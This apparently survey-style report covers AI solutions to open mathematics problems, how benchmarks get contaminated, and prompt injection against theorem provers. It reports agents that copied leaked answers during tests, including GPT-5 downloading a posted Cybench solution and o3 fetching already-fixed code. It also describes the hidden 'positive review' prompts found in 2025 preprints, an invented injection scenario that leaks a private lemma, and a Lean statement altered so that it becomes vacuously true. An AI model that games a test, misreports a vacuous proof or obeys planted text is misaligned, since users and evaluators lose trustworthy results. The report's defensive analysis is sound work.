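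People may have better grounds to believe a solution is new when the problem is more important. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades and most believed it was true, so a published counterexample would have been hard to overlook. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem, and nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper assessing the proof. Work on an important problem can still lead to a dispute over credit, as OpenAI's later work on the Navier–Stokes equations did.

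### How many problems AI has solved

Tao set up a public wiki that records AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues classified the results known then. The table lists problem numbers, and its last column includes Aletheia's own results.

| Category | Aletheia's 13 results | New results from all language models |
|---|---|---|
| First full solution | 652, 1051 | 205, 281, 401, 543, 652, 728, 729, 1051 |
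| First solution to part of a problem | 654, 1040 | 654, 1040 |
| Own argument, but a solution already existed | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | Not counted |
| Published solution found by search | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | Not counted |

By this count, language models had produced eight full solutions and two partial ones on their own. Even this count is generous. The same paper says that Problem 281 had an earlier published solution, although the AI proof is different, and Barreto's remark about earlier human arguments applies to four of the eight. The team thinks it plausible that people had found all the remaining solutions years before but never published them because they seemed too minor.

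The numbers have risen since then. AlphaProof Nexus added its nine solutions in May, and on August 1 OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems from its then-unreleased Astra model. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results up to May had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models.

Bloom's site had 483 solved problems out of 1,179 in early 2026. By August it had 565 solved and 652 open. The solved totals include human and AI solutions, and both new proofs and old ones that someone found. Bloom was also still adding problems. The increase of 82 is therefore weak evidence of how much AI systems solved by themselves.

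The most recent count comes from Epoch AI (2026), which built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them.

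## When the answers are online: contamination of evaluations

Mathematicians benefit when an AI system finds an old solution to an Erdős problem, but finding existing solutions spoils a test of reasoning. Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. Many benchmark questions are on the web with their answers, and systems that search the web sometimes find them.

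### Training contamination and search-time contamination

Training contamination occurs when a model's training data contain the test questions and their answers, so that the model can answer from memory. Search-time contamination occurs when the model finds the answers online during the test. A model whose training data end in June cannot have memorized a proof that first appeared in August, but if it can search the web, it may find that proof within hours of publication.

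A valid proof does not reveal either kind, since the kernel accepts both copied and original proofs. Prose proofs sometimes contain more clues. According to *First Proof Second Batch*, several AI solutions to a geometry problem reused the terminology and even the labels of an earlier paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. They did not cite him, and in places they followed his phrasing line by line. A Lean version of the same argument could leave out all these clues.

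### Benchmark copies on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured how often search agents find the answers to benchmark questions. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They then checked the web addresses each agent had retrieved for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

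| Benchmark | Questions | Share for which an agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, each asked four times | 1.9–4.2% |

These copies include the correct answers. On one HLE question, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, found the correct one in a copy of the benchmark, and submitted that instead.

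On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on the questions where it had retrieved a copy than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percent. This is better evidence than the first comparison because both runs use the same questions. The rerun also showed an effect on Sonar Deep Research's GPQA answers that the first comparison had missed.

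The method for finding copies is crude. For HLE, it flags any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", whether or not the agent read an answer there, and it does not check other websites. The rates also depend on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

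### What a leak does to a score

The effect on a total score depends on how many questions leak and how much each leak helps. If the 15 percent drop means 15 percentage points, then for a benchmark where 3 percent of questions leak:

```
change in total score = share of questions affected × change in accuracy on them
                      = 0.03 × 15 points
                      = 0.45 points
```

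On HLE, that is 75 affected questions and about 11 extra correct answers out of 2,500, or 0.45 points. Han and colleagues argue that even small leaks matter because small differences decide which model ranks first. Their example is OpenAI's o3, which beat o4-mini by 2.2 points on HLE. A shift of 0.45 points would not have reversed that result, but it could reverse a closer one. The estimate covers only the copies on Hugging Face.

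This average doesn't help in judging success on a single open problem. If a system finds the solution online, its success doesn't show whether it could have proved the theorem itself, however rare such finds are on other questions. Small sets of problems have nearly the same weakness. One leaked answer among FirstProof's ten problems can change the score by 10 percentage points, which would reduce Aletheia's 6 out of 10 to 5.

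### Three types of leak

A copy of a benchmark in the search results does not always help the agent, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated three types of leak in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested six sets of medical questions, mostly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba whose searches and reasoning they could inspect.

| Type of leak | What the agent retrieves | Accuracy on the affected questions |
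|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address names the benchmark or belongs to a site that hosts test questions | Higher on four benchmarks, lower on two |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | No consistent change |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Usually higher, often by a wide margin |

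The team found metadata leaks by matching web addresses, and context leaks by measuring how much of the question's text appeared on a page. A language model judged whether a page gave the answer. People checked its judgments on one benchmark and found that it had missed about one in six leaked answers.

The agent found explicit answers to about 1 percent of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent benchmark, and to 24 percent of those in MedMCQA, an older one drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. Exam-preparation sites and forums have copied the older questions many times. Wang and colleagues write that the agent was over 95 percent accurate once it had found the answer, however hard the task. But they report only 74 percent for MedXpertQA, which is still far above the agent's overall 41 percent.

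On MedMCQA, the agent answered about 95 percent of questions correctly when it had found the answer and about 85 percent when it had not. If the two groups of questions were equally difficult, the leaks raised its total score by about 2.5 points. That is over five times the estimate from the Scale AI figures, mainly because many more questions leaked.

The largest inflation that Wang and colleagues report, up to 4 percent, is for 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. It appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8 percent) and its score on those with no metadata leak (20.8 percent). But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap may come from leaks that the detector missed or from differences in difficulty.

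A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 97 percent without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99 percent with it.

### Solutions found through other tools

An agent can find answers online without a search tool. CAISI, the AI testing center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the logs of its past agent tests in late 2025 and found several cases where agents had used their programming tools to find answers online. One test was Cybench, where agents must break into a system or examine its files to recover a secret string. The tasks come from old hacking competitions, and competitors had posted many of the solutions. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a posted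 solution with a command-line program, searched its text for the format of the secret string, and submitted the match.

CAISI also ran SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in real software. It left internet access on so agents could install the packages they needed. OpenAI's o3 used this access to download newer versions of the software that already included the fix.

These cases were rare. On Cybench, CAISI counted three for GPT-5 and one for o3. It also counted two for o3 among the 498 SWE-bench tasks. The counts may be too low, because CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs and had people confirm only the cases the tool flagged. The cases still show that a prover with no search tool could copy a proof if its operator let its code go online to install Lean packages.

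Cutting off internet access would not have stopped every leak. On Cybench, CAISI had accidentally left one solution in a configuration file on the test machine, and agents found it.

### Traces of earlier searches

Agents can also contaminate a test for later agents. Anthropic discovered this while running BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some commercial websites automatically turn each search into a permanent page with the query in its address, and search engines then list these pages. When many agents work on the same question, their queries build up on the public web, where other agents can find them. One agent correctly concluded that several AI agents had already searched for its puzzle and that the pages it saw contained no real matches.

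Such a page may show only how an earlier agent broke the question into parts, or what it guessed, and not the answer itself. Nobody appears to have measured how much this helps later agents. A model could also infer from it that its task is a test. In mathematics, an agent that typed a promising lemma into such a website could leave it there for the next agent to find.

Training contamination stops changing once a model has finished training, whereas these traces can grow each time somebody runs the benchmark. They are also hard to block, because an ordinary online shop would not be on a list of sites that host test answers. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses was not enough.

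### Two designs for mathematics

FirstProof and FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's benchmark of open Erdős problems, both try to make sure that there is no solution to find.

| | FirstProof, first batch | FirstProof, second batch | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10, solved but unpublished | 10, solved but unpublished | 68, open in August 2026 |
| Internet use | Unrestricted | Calls to the AI models, and limited downloads such as papers | None, but the model gets an offline collection of papers |
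| Solution found before the test | Organizers drop the problem | Organizers drop the problem | Problem does not qualify as open |
| Solution or key idea found later | Authors comment on it, with no formal grade | A correct proof still passes, and referees can criticize its citations | Epoch can leave out problems solved before a model's training cutoff |

### FirstProof: unpublished is not always new

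For the first batch of questions, Abouzaid and colleagues let systems search the internet because mathematicians do so in their research. They posted their own answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. They had tried roughly 20 candidate questions on AI systems and kept only those for which the systems found no existing answer. To keep the questions out of training data, they turned off the setting that shares conversations with the developers, though Google still stored the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

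Some relevant material was online anyway. Martin Hairer, who wrote Problem 1, had once posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of a proof. In the organizers' tests, GPT-5.2 Pro found and quoted the note, but its answer was unacceptable because it presented the sketch as a detailed proof.

Problem 10 asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI answer was correct and needed less computation than the solution by the problem's author, Tamara Kolda. She searched for the main idea and found it in a 2016 paper, which the AI answer did not cite. The model may have found the paper by searching, been trained on it, or arrived at the idea independently. Keeping Kolda's own solution private could not rule out the first two possibilities, because the main idea of the better solution was already in print.

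In the second batch, the organizers ran all four systems themselves on fresh cloud machines, with a 24-hour limit, and published the logs. They also tested the candidate problems again, this time under agreements that the companies would not keep the data. They dropped one problem because it reduced immediately to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

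Schwartz's problem survived this screening although it was a variant of a conjecture he had already proved in print. He had written it so that his published theorem would not apply directly. A system would have to either find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and adapt the argument. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his argument. Recognizing and adapting a relevant proof is a real research skill, though a different one from inventing a proof.

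Referees considered citations as well as mathematics, but the organizers told them to give any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", which counts as a pass, however bad its citations. The score therefore measures whether a system can produce a correct proof, and readers have to check the referees' reports to see how much it borrowed.

The organizers cannot reuse the problems in either batch once they publish the solutions, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year.

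### FrontierMath Erdős: open problems on a fixed budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids the need for secret answers by using open problems and requiring a Lean proof or disproof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. The model works on a machine with no network access, where it can search 476,000 arXiv mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Only the finished Lean file leaves the machine, and comparator checks it.

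A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The fixed budget prevents a team from trying repeatedly and reporting only the success. Astra also disproved Problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, but that attempt cost $405, so it does not count towards the score. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra brought its total to five problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

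Bloom chose problems that he considered important and difficult, and mathematicians have studied many of them for decades. This makes a forgotten solution much less likely than it was among the 700 problems that Aletheia attempted. A model could still find a forgotten proof in the offline papers, and comparator would accept a Lean translation of it. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that an open problem may need only a small change to a known method. A solution may therefore contain no new idea, even if the model had no known solution to copy.

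Astra's repeated attempts give some evidence about where its proofs came from. It disproved Problem 74 six times, and on a first look these disproofs seemed to use three different arguments, which would be surprising if it were copying a single source. Its two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same, but that is weak evidence of copying, since a model can easily arrive at the same idea twice.

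By the end of October, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had been solved. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. This has not affected the scores so far, because every model Epoch has tested finished training before any of the solutions appeared. For later models, Epoch can remove the solved problems and compare all models on the rest, which would leave at most 51 problems for a model trained after October.

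This rule depends on keeping the models offline. With web access, a model could have looked up the 17 solutions as soon as they were published, even if its training had ended months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concedes that the benchmark has no strong protection against training contamination and that published solutions will eventually end up in training data. It adds that failures will still be informative, because if a new model fails to solve a problem that an older one solved, it is probably weaker at mathematics.

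### Comparing the remedies

Removing web access gives the best protection against search-time contamination, provided that every tool is cut off and the answers aren't stored on the machine. But it also removes legitimate help. Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and leaked answers on Hugging Face explain only a small part of the difference. A test without the web measures what a prover can do alone, which may be much less than a mathematician would get from it in practice.

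Blocking particular sites keeps more of that help, but works only for sites the tester knows about. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered the overall scores on HLE and SimpleQA only modestly, and they suspect that papers, blogs and other copies leak answers too. The owners of HLE and GPQA require users to request access, but other people had uploaded open copies, and some had removed the marker text meant to help developers keep the questions out of training data.

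A dated snapshot lets a system read the literature while excluding anything published after a chosen day. Han and colleagues imitated one by setting Perplexity's search to exclude pages published after each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those with no search, which suggests that much of the benefit came from older material. However, the filter relied on each page's recorded date and could let undated pages through. A stored collection like Epoch's is more reliable because nothing can enter it during the test.

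The drawback is that the system cannot use recent results, which in Epoch's case means anything after 2022. It could still get the kind of help Rethlas got, since Rethlas's counterexample drew on papers from 2006 and 2019. In an earlier test on conjectures about integer sequences, access to the same kind of snapshot made no difference to accuracy. This may reflect those particular conjectures, or the difficulty of turning a paper into Lean, more than the value of reading. For example, the first Lean version of OpenAI's 18-page unit distance proof was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

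A snapshot also fails to prevent contamination if the test questions come from material in it. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78 percent. A prover that searches arXiv would have the same problem on a test built from theorems in arXiv papers.

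Reviewing the logs can identify contaminated answers so that testers can discount them, though it does not prevent contamination. It is especially useful for open problems, where one leaked solution decides the result and there are few enough successes to read each log in full. It can also reveal behaviour that a score would not show, such as an OpenAI model's search for other systems' private solutions. But many commercial systems provide only a summary and a list of sources, and even a complete log cannot show what a model remembers from training.

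Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the result, but it also puts the questions and answers back on the web. Han and colleagues released their complete logs to allow such checks, but they warn that shared logs can spread benchmark answers further. This matters little for FirstProof, because the organizers retire the problems anyway. For a benchmark that will be reused, it would be better to give the logs to independent reviewers and publish only their findings.

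## Hidden instructions in papers: prompt injection through the literature

Prompt injection through a paper can harm the person using the prover, whereas a leaked answer only spoils a test. Hidden instructions may lead a prover to waste days of work, report a proof of the wrong theorem or reveal unpublished results. Some papers already contain such instructions, although they were written for AI reviewers.

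### Why a model can mistake a paper for its user

A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one sequence of text. For example, *DreamProver* (2026) describes a Lean prover that builds its own library of lemmas. Its prompt contains a request for a Lean proof, rules about indentation, and a ban on using `sorry` or changing the theorem statement. Next comes a line saying that the model may use the following theorems without proving them. The program pastes the theorems in there, separated from the rules above only by wording and layout.

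Pasting text into a model's prompt is fairly safe when the text consists of theorems that Lean has already checked. But if a program pasted in passages from papers, a sentence in one of them could look like another rule in the prompt.

Developers label the parts of the text that come from a user or a tool, and train models to give the user priority. Models learn to do this, but nothing enforces it the way a kernel enforces the rules of logic. A prover also can't ignore every command in a paper, because it needs to follow mathematical ones such as "let *n* be even" or "apply Lemma 3" to use the paper. It has to judge from context which commands belong to the mathematics, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

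### The preprints of July 2025

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 English-language preprints on arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025) dates the Nikkei report to 1 July.

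The hidden instructions were in white text on a white background or in a tiny font. A person sees blank space, but a program that extracts the file's text also gets the hidden words. Selecting the text with a cursor reveals them too, as Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows for a preprint on clustering. The Decoder published a list of examples found with OpenAI's o3-pro model and then spot-checked, so a model can also help find such text.

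Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 affected papers and sorted the prompts by instruction. In at least ten, the only instruction was to give a positive review, sometimes without mentioning weaknesses. In three, it was to recommend acceptance, and others combined the two or specified which strengths to praise. At least six of the papers were second or third versions. Authors can replace a paper on arXiv at any time, so an index built from a clean first version may pick up hidden text when it updates.

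The reactions mostly concerned the conduct of authors and reviewers. According to The Decoder, a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. Springer Nature allows some use of AI in peer review, but Elsevier prohibits it. Lin considers the hidden prompts a new form of research misconduct.

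Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* relays a comment from the journal *Nature* that it was unclear how often AI reviewers act on the prompts. Later, *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) concluded that hidden instructions in uploaded documents can manipulate models used for peer review. Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, ran an article headlined *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. Neither finding gives a success rate for the 18 arXiv papers, because that would depend on which models, if any, their reviewers used.

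A 2026 workshop paper cited in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) argues that authors can game an AI reviewer without hidden text, by changing only a paper's presentation. A filter for planted instructions would not catch this.

### How often injection succeeds in 2026

The most detailed figures on prompt injection come from system cards, in which developers report tests of a new model. These figures cover agents that browse, write code or operate a computer, but not theorem provers.

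Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a browser test with 110 environments. Each contains an attack that the agent is certain to see, and the attacker gets ten attempts. The coding test uses 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each. Its automated attacker, from the security company Gray Swan, had trained on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

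| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Browser | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |

In both tests, the safeguards include probes that inspect retrieved text before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

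The browser results are a large improvement over the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 percent of the time in a similar test without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the July results with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

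The coding results show that a low success rate for one set of attacks doesn't guarantee a low rate for the next. In July, an earlier version of the Gray Swan attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in only 0.56 percent of attempts. The September figure isn't strictly comparable, because that test sent some requests to an older model, but the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, since a real attacker would know less about the target and get fewer attempts. The results of the September browser test may not hold for new attacks either, because its attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on the newer models.

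When a classifier detects a risky topic such as cybersecurity in a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products pass the request to an earlier model, usually Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Many provers also combine several models, with a cheaper one to summarize or rank material, so an attacker needs to fool only one of the models that read outside text.

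Gray Swan's benchmark, built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, compares models from different developers. It grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. On the September version, which has 1,804 attacks, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. For most models, the rate was between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic published these figures, and the models did not all have the same safeguards.

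OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so the result may overstate its resistance. GPT-Red is still a harder test than human attackers are. OpenAI found that it succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

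These rates also apply only when the agent encounters an attack. Suppose a prover opens 1,000 papers, one paper in 10,000 contains an attack (an invented figure), and attacks succeed as often as they did against Fable 5.1 in the browser test.

```
expected successes = papers opened × share with an attack × success rate
                   = 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0264
                   = 0.00264
```

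That is about one success in 380 such runs. But an attacker who knows which open problem people are giving to provers can post a paper that matches the likely searches, and the average over all papers is then a poor estimate of the risk.

### An invented example: a paper on prime numbers

There appears to be no published report of a successful prompt injection against a theorem prover. The following example is invented.

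Suppose a mathematician asks a prover to work on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Her project folder contains an unpublished lemma. While searching for earlier work, the prover finds a paper on sums of primes that contains a hidden instruction to AI systems. If the model follows the instruction, what can happen next depends on how the prover searches.

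| Level of access | Does the planted text reach the prover? | Where a search could send the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Closed library | No, unless it got past the library's reviewers | Nowhere, if the library is on the prover's own machine |
| Literature index | Only if the index kept that passage | To the index's host, as part of a query |
| Cached web | Yes, if the cache holds the full paper | To the cache's operator, as part of a query |
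| Live web | Yes | To any site, including the attacker's |

With live access, the prover can leak the lemma just by opening a web page whose address contains the lemma's text, because the server that receives the request can record the address. The table covers only search. If the prover can also run code with network access, the lemma can reach the attacker at any of the last three levels.

An index that stores only theorem statements is safer, because it leaves out text hidden elsewhere in the paper. But an attacker could put the instruction inside a theorem. TheoremSearch would pick up white text there because it reads LaTeX source. Matlas uses text recognition, which should miss white text if it works from images of the pages. In both engines, the instruction could also reach the language model that rewords the theorems, and distort an entry before any prover searches for it.

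### What the kernel stops

Suppose the planted text says that Goldbach's conjecture follows from a certain lemma, but the lemma is false. The kernel would reject every attempt to prove the lemma, and if a formal prover assumed it instead, it would appear in Lean's list of the axioms used. The mathematician would waste time and money on computing, but she would not get a false theorem.

The kernel does not protect the statement itself. Here is Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, followed by an altered version that has a one-line proof:

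```
theorem target (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := sorry

theorem target (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

Only the assumption `h` has changed in the statement. No natural number is less than 0, so the second theorem is vacuously true, and the kernel correctly accepts it. If the prover then reports that Lean has checked a proof of `target`, the mathematician may believe that the prover has settled a famous problem.

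DreamProver's prompt forbids changes to the statement, but that rule is only text, and the model may follow a planted instruction instead. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) describes a stronger method, in which a program takes only the proof body from the model's answer and attaches it to the original statement. In the example, `h` would again be the assumption 2 < *n*, so Lean would reject the proof. Comparator gives similar protection. Neither method helps if the prover wrote the formal statement itself and nobody has reviewed it.

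The kernel can't prevent disclosure, because the prover can send the lemma off the machine long before there is a proof to check. It also can't stop hostile code, which could run as soon as the prover builds a Lean project recommended in the planted text.

A sandbox limits what such code can reach. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a prover that runs its Lean code in a sandbox and returns the results of each run to the model so that it can correct its errors. If a prover with the same design built a stranger's project, the project could print a message that the model would then read, despite the sandbox.

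### Why natural-language provers are more exposed

A natural-language prover faces the same risks of disclosure and hostile code, and it has no kernel to reject a false lemma. If planted text leads it to cite a false theorem, that theorem becomes a step in the proof.

Another model usually checks the result, but that model may read the same paper. Rethlas's verification agent is instructed to check that cited statements exist and apply, and a careful check requires opening the source. The hidden text can then reach both the prover and the checker. An instruction to give a favourable verdict, like those of July 2025, would target the checker. Using a checker from another developer might help, though an attack that works on one model often works on others. Gray Swan chose the attacks in its benchmark because they work across models.

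Natural-language provers also benefit from advice about methods, such as ReasFlow uses, which is the hardest kind of text to screen. This advice is meant to change what the system does, so a filter that removed every sentence telling the reader to do something would remove useful advice too.

When a formal prover reads papers, the kernel still protects the correctness of its final proof, but it can't stop an instruction hidden in a paper from wasting the prover's time. Archon, for example, looked up the papers behind Jensen's theorem. If one of them had contained a planted instruction, it could have wasted some of Archon's 80 hours of work.

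### Defences and what they cost

Indexing only theorem statements removes most of the places where someone could hide an instruction, but also the proofs, definitions and remarks that a prover may need. With only the statements, Rethlas would be unable to check definitions in the source paper, and the AI co-mathematician would be unable to extract methods from proofs.

A filter can also look for hidden text, for example by comparing the words in a file with the words visible on the page. This would have caught the preprints of 2025. But if no person will read the paper, the attacker can put the instruction in ordinary visible text.

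A more general defence uses separate models for reading and acting. The first model reads papers but has no other tools and cannot see the mathematician's files. It fills in a fixed form with details such as a theorem's assumptions, conclusion and source. The second model can run code and see the unpublished lemma, but it receives only the form, so instructions planted in a paper no longer directly reach a model with access to private material.

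The reader can still copy a false theorem into the form, and a free-text field can still carry an instruction. A stricter form makes the system safer but leaves out whatever its designer did not expect to need. Rethlas found its successful plan while exploring papers related to two failed plans, and a form might have prevented that kind of exploration.

Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions. Removing either the private data or every means of sending it out protects against disclosure, even if the model follows a planted instruction. The mathematician could therefore let the prover search first without her lemma, then disconnect it from the network, add the lemma and continue from the papers it had saved. The prover could then no longer look up a result that turns out to matter only once it has the lemma. A planted instruction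 in the saved papers could also still lead it to do useless work or alter the statement.

Probes for detecting injected instructions preserve more of the prover's abilities. In the harder coding test, they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent. That is still too high to protect an unpublished result, because a single leak is enough to expose it. The probes might also raise false alarms on mathematical prose, which is full of commands to the reader.

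Finally, a person can check the statement. For a formal proof, this takes little effort compared with the work it protects. For Anderson's question, it meant reviewing 30 lines. The reviewer has to read the definitions as well as the theorem, because an attacker who cannot edit the line that states Goldbach's conjecture could still change the file's definition of "prime". A prose proof has no such short file, so an expert has to check the whole argument and open the papers it cites.

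## Reading a stored copy of the internet: OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents could read a cached version of the internet while they worked. Using a cache limited their contact with outside websites, but a dispute still arose over where their ideas came from. Two mathematicians working on closely related equations had put unpublished drafts into an OpenAI product, and it is impossible to tell from the limits on web access whether those drafts helped.

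### A singularity with a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
∇·u = 0
```

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* an external force. The second line means the fluid cannot be compressed. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time.

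The official problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no external force always keeps moving smoothly, in infinite space (A) or periodic space (B). Under C and D, the motion can break down in those same two settings when a smooth external force is allowed. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. The fluid in its proof starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its energy stays finite throughout. This does not contradict A or B, so the result leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity with no force.

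If a force is allowed, one can choose any motion and then work out the force that produces it. The difficulty is keeping that force smooth. A much simpler equation shows why. Suppose an object's speed is *u* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *t* = 1.

```
if u′ = f         the force must be f = 1/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite
if u′ = u² + f    the force can be f = 0, because u′ and u² are equal
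```

In the second equation, the motion speeds itself up. OpenAI's proof needs a similar but far more delicate balance, in which the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks.

The general strategy had already been published. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singularity from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a solution with a smooth force and no singularity, but the combined force may not be smooth. Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach in his 2021 dissertation, and by 2023 the two had used it to produce a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Their force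 was too rough to meet the prize problem's conditions.

Lean has checked OpenAI's proof, though Quanta notes that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine he was thrilled that it was solved. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on 21 November that many people considered the Navier–Stokes result credible but that it had no formal recognition yet. The Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

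### How the run worked

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems and decided to try the model on all the open ones. It gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on versions A and B and others on C and D. Agents could run code and exchange messages within their group, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

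OpenAI also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a singularity that forms without any external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on in new prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

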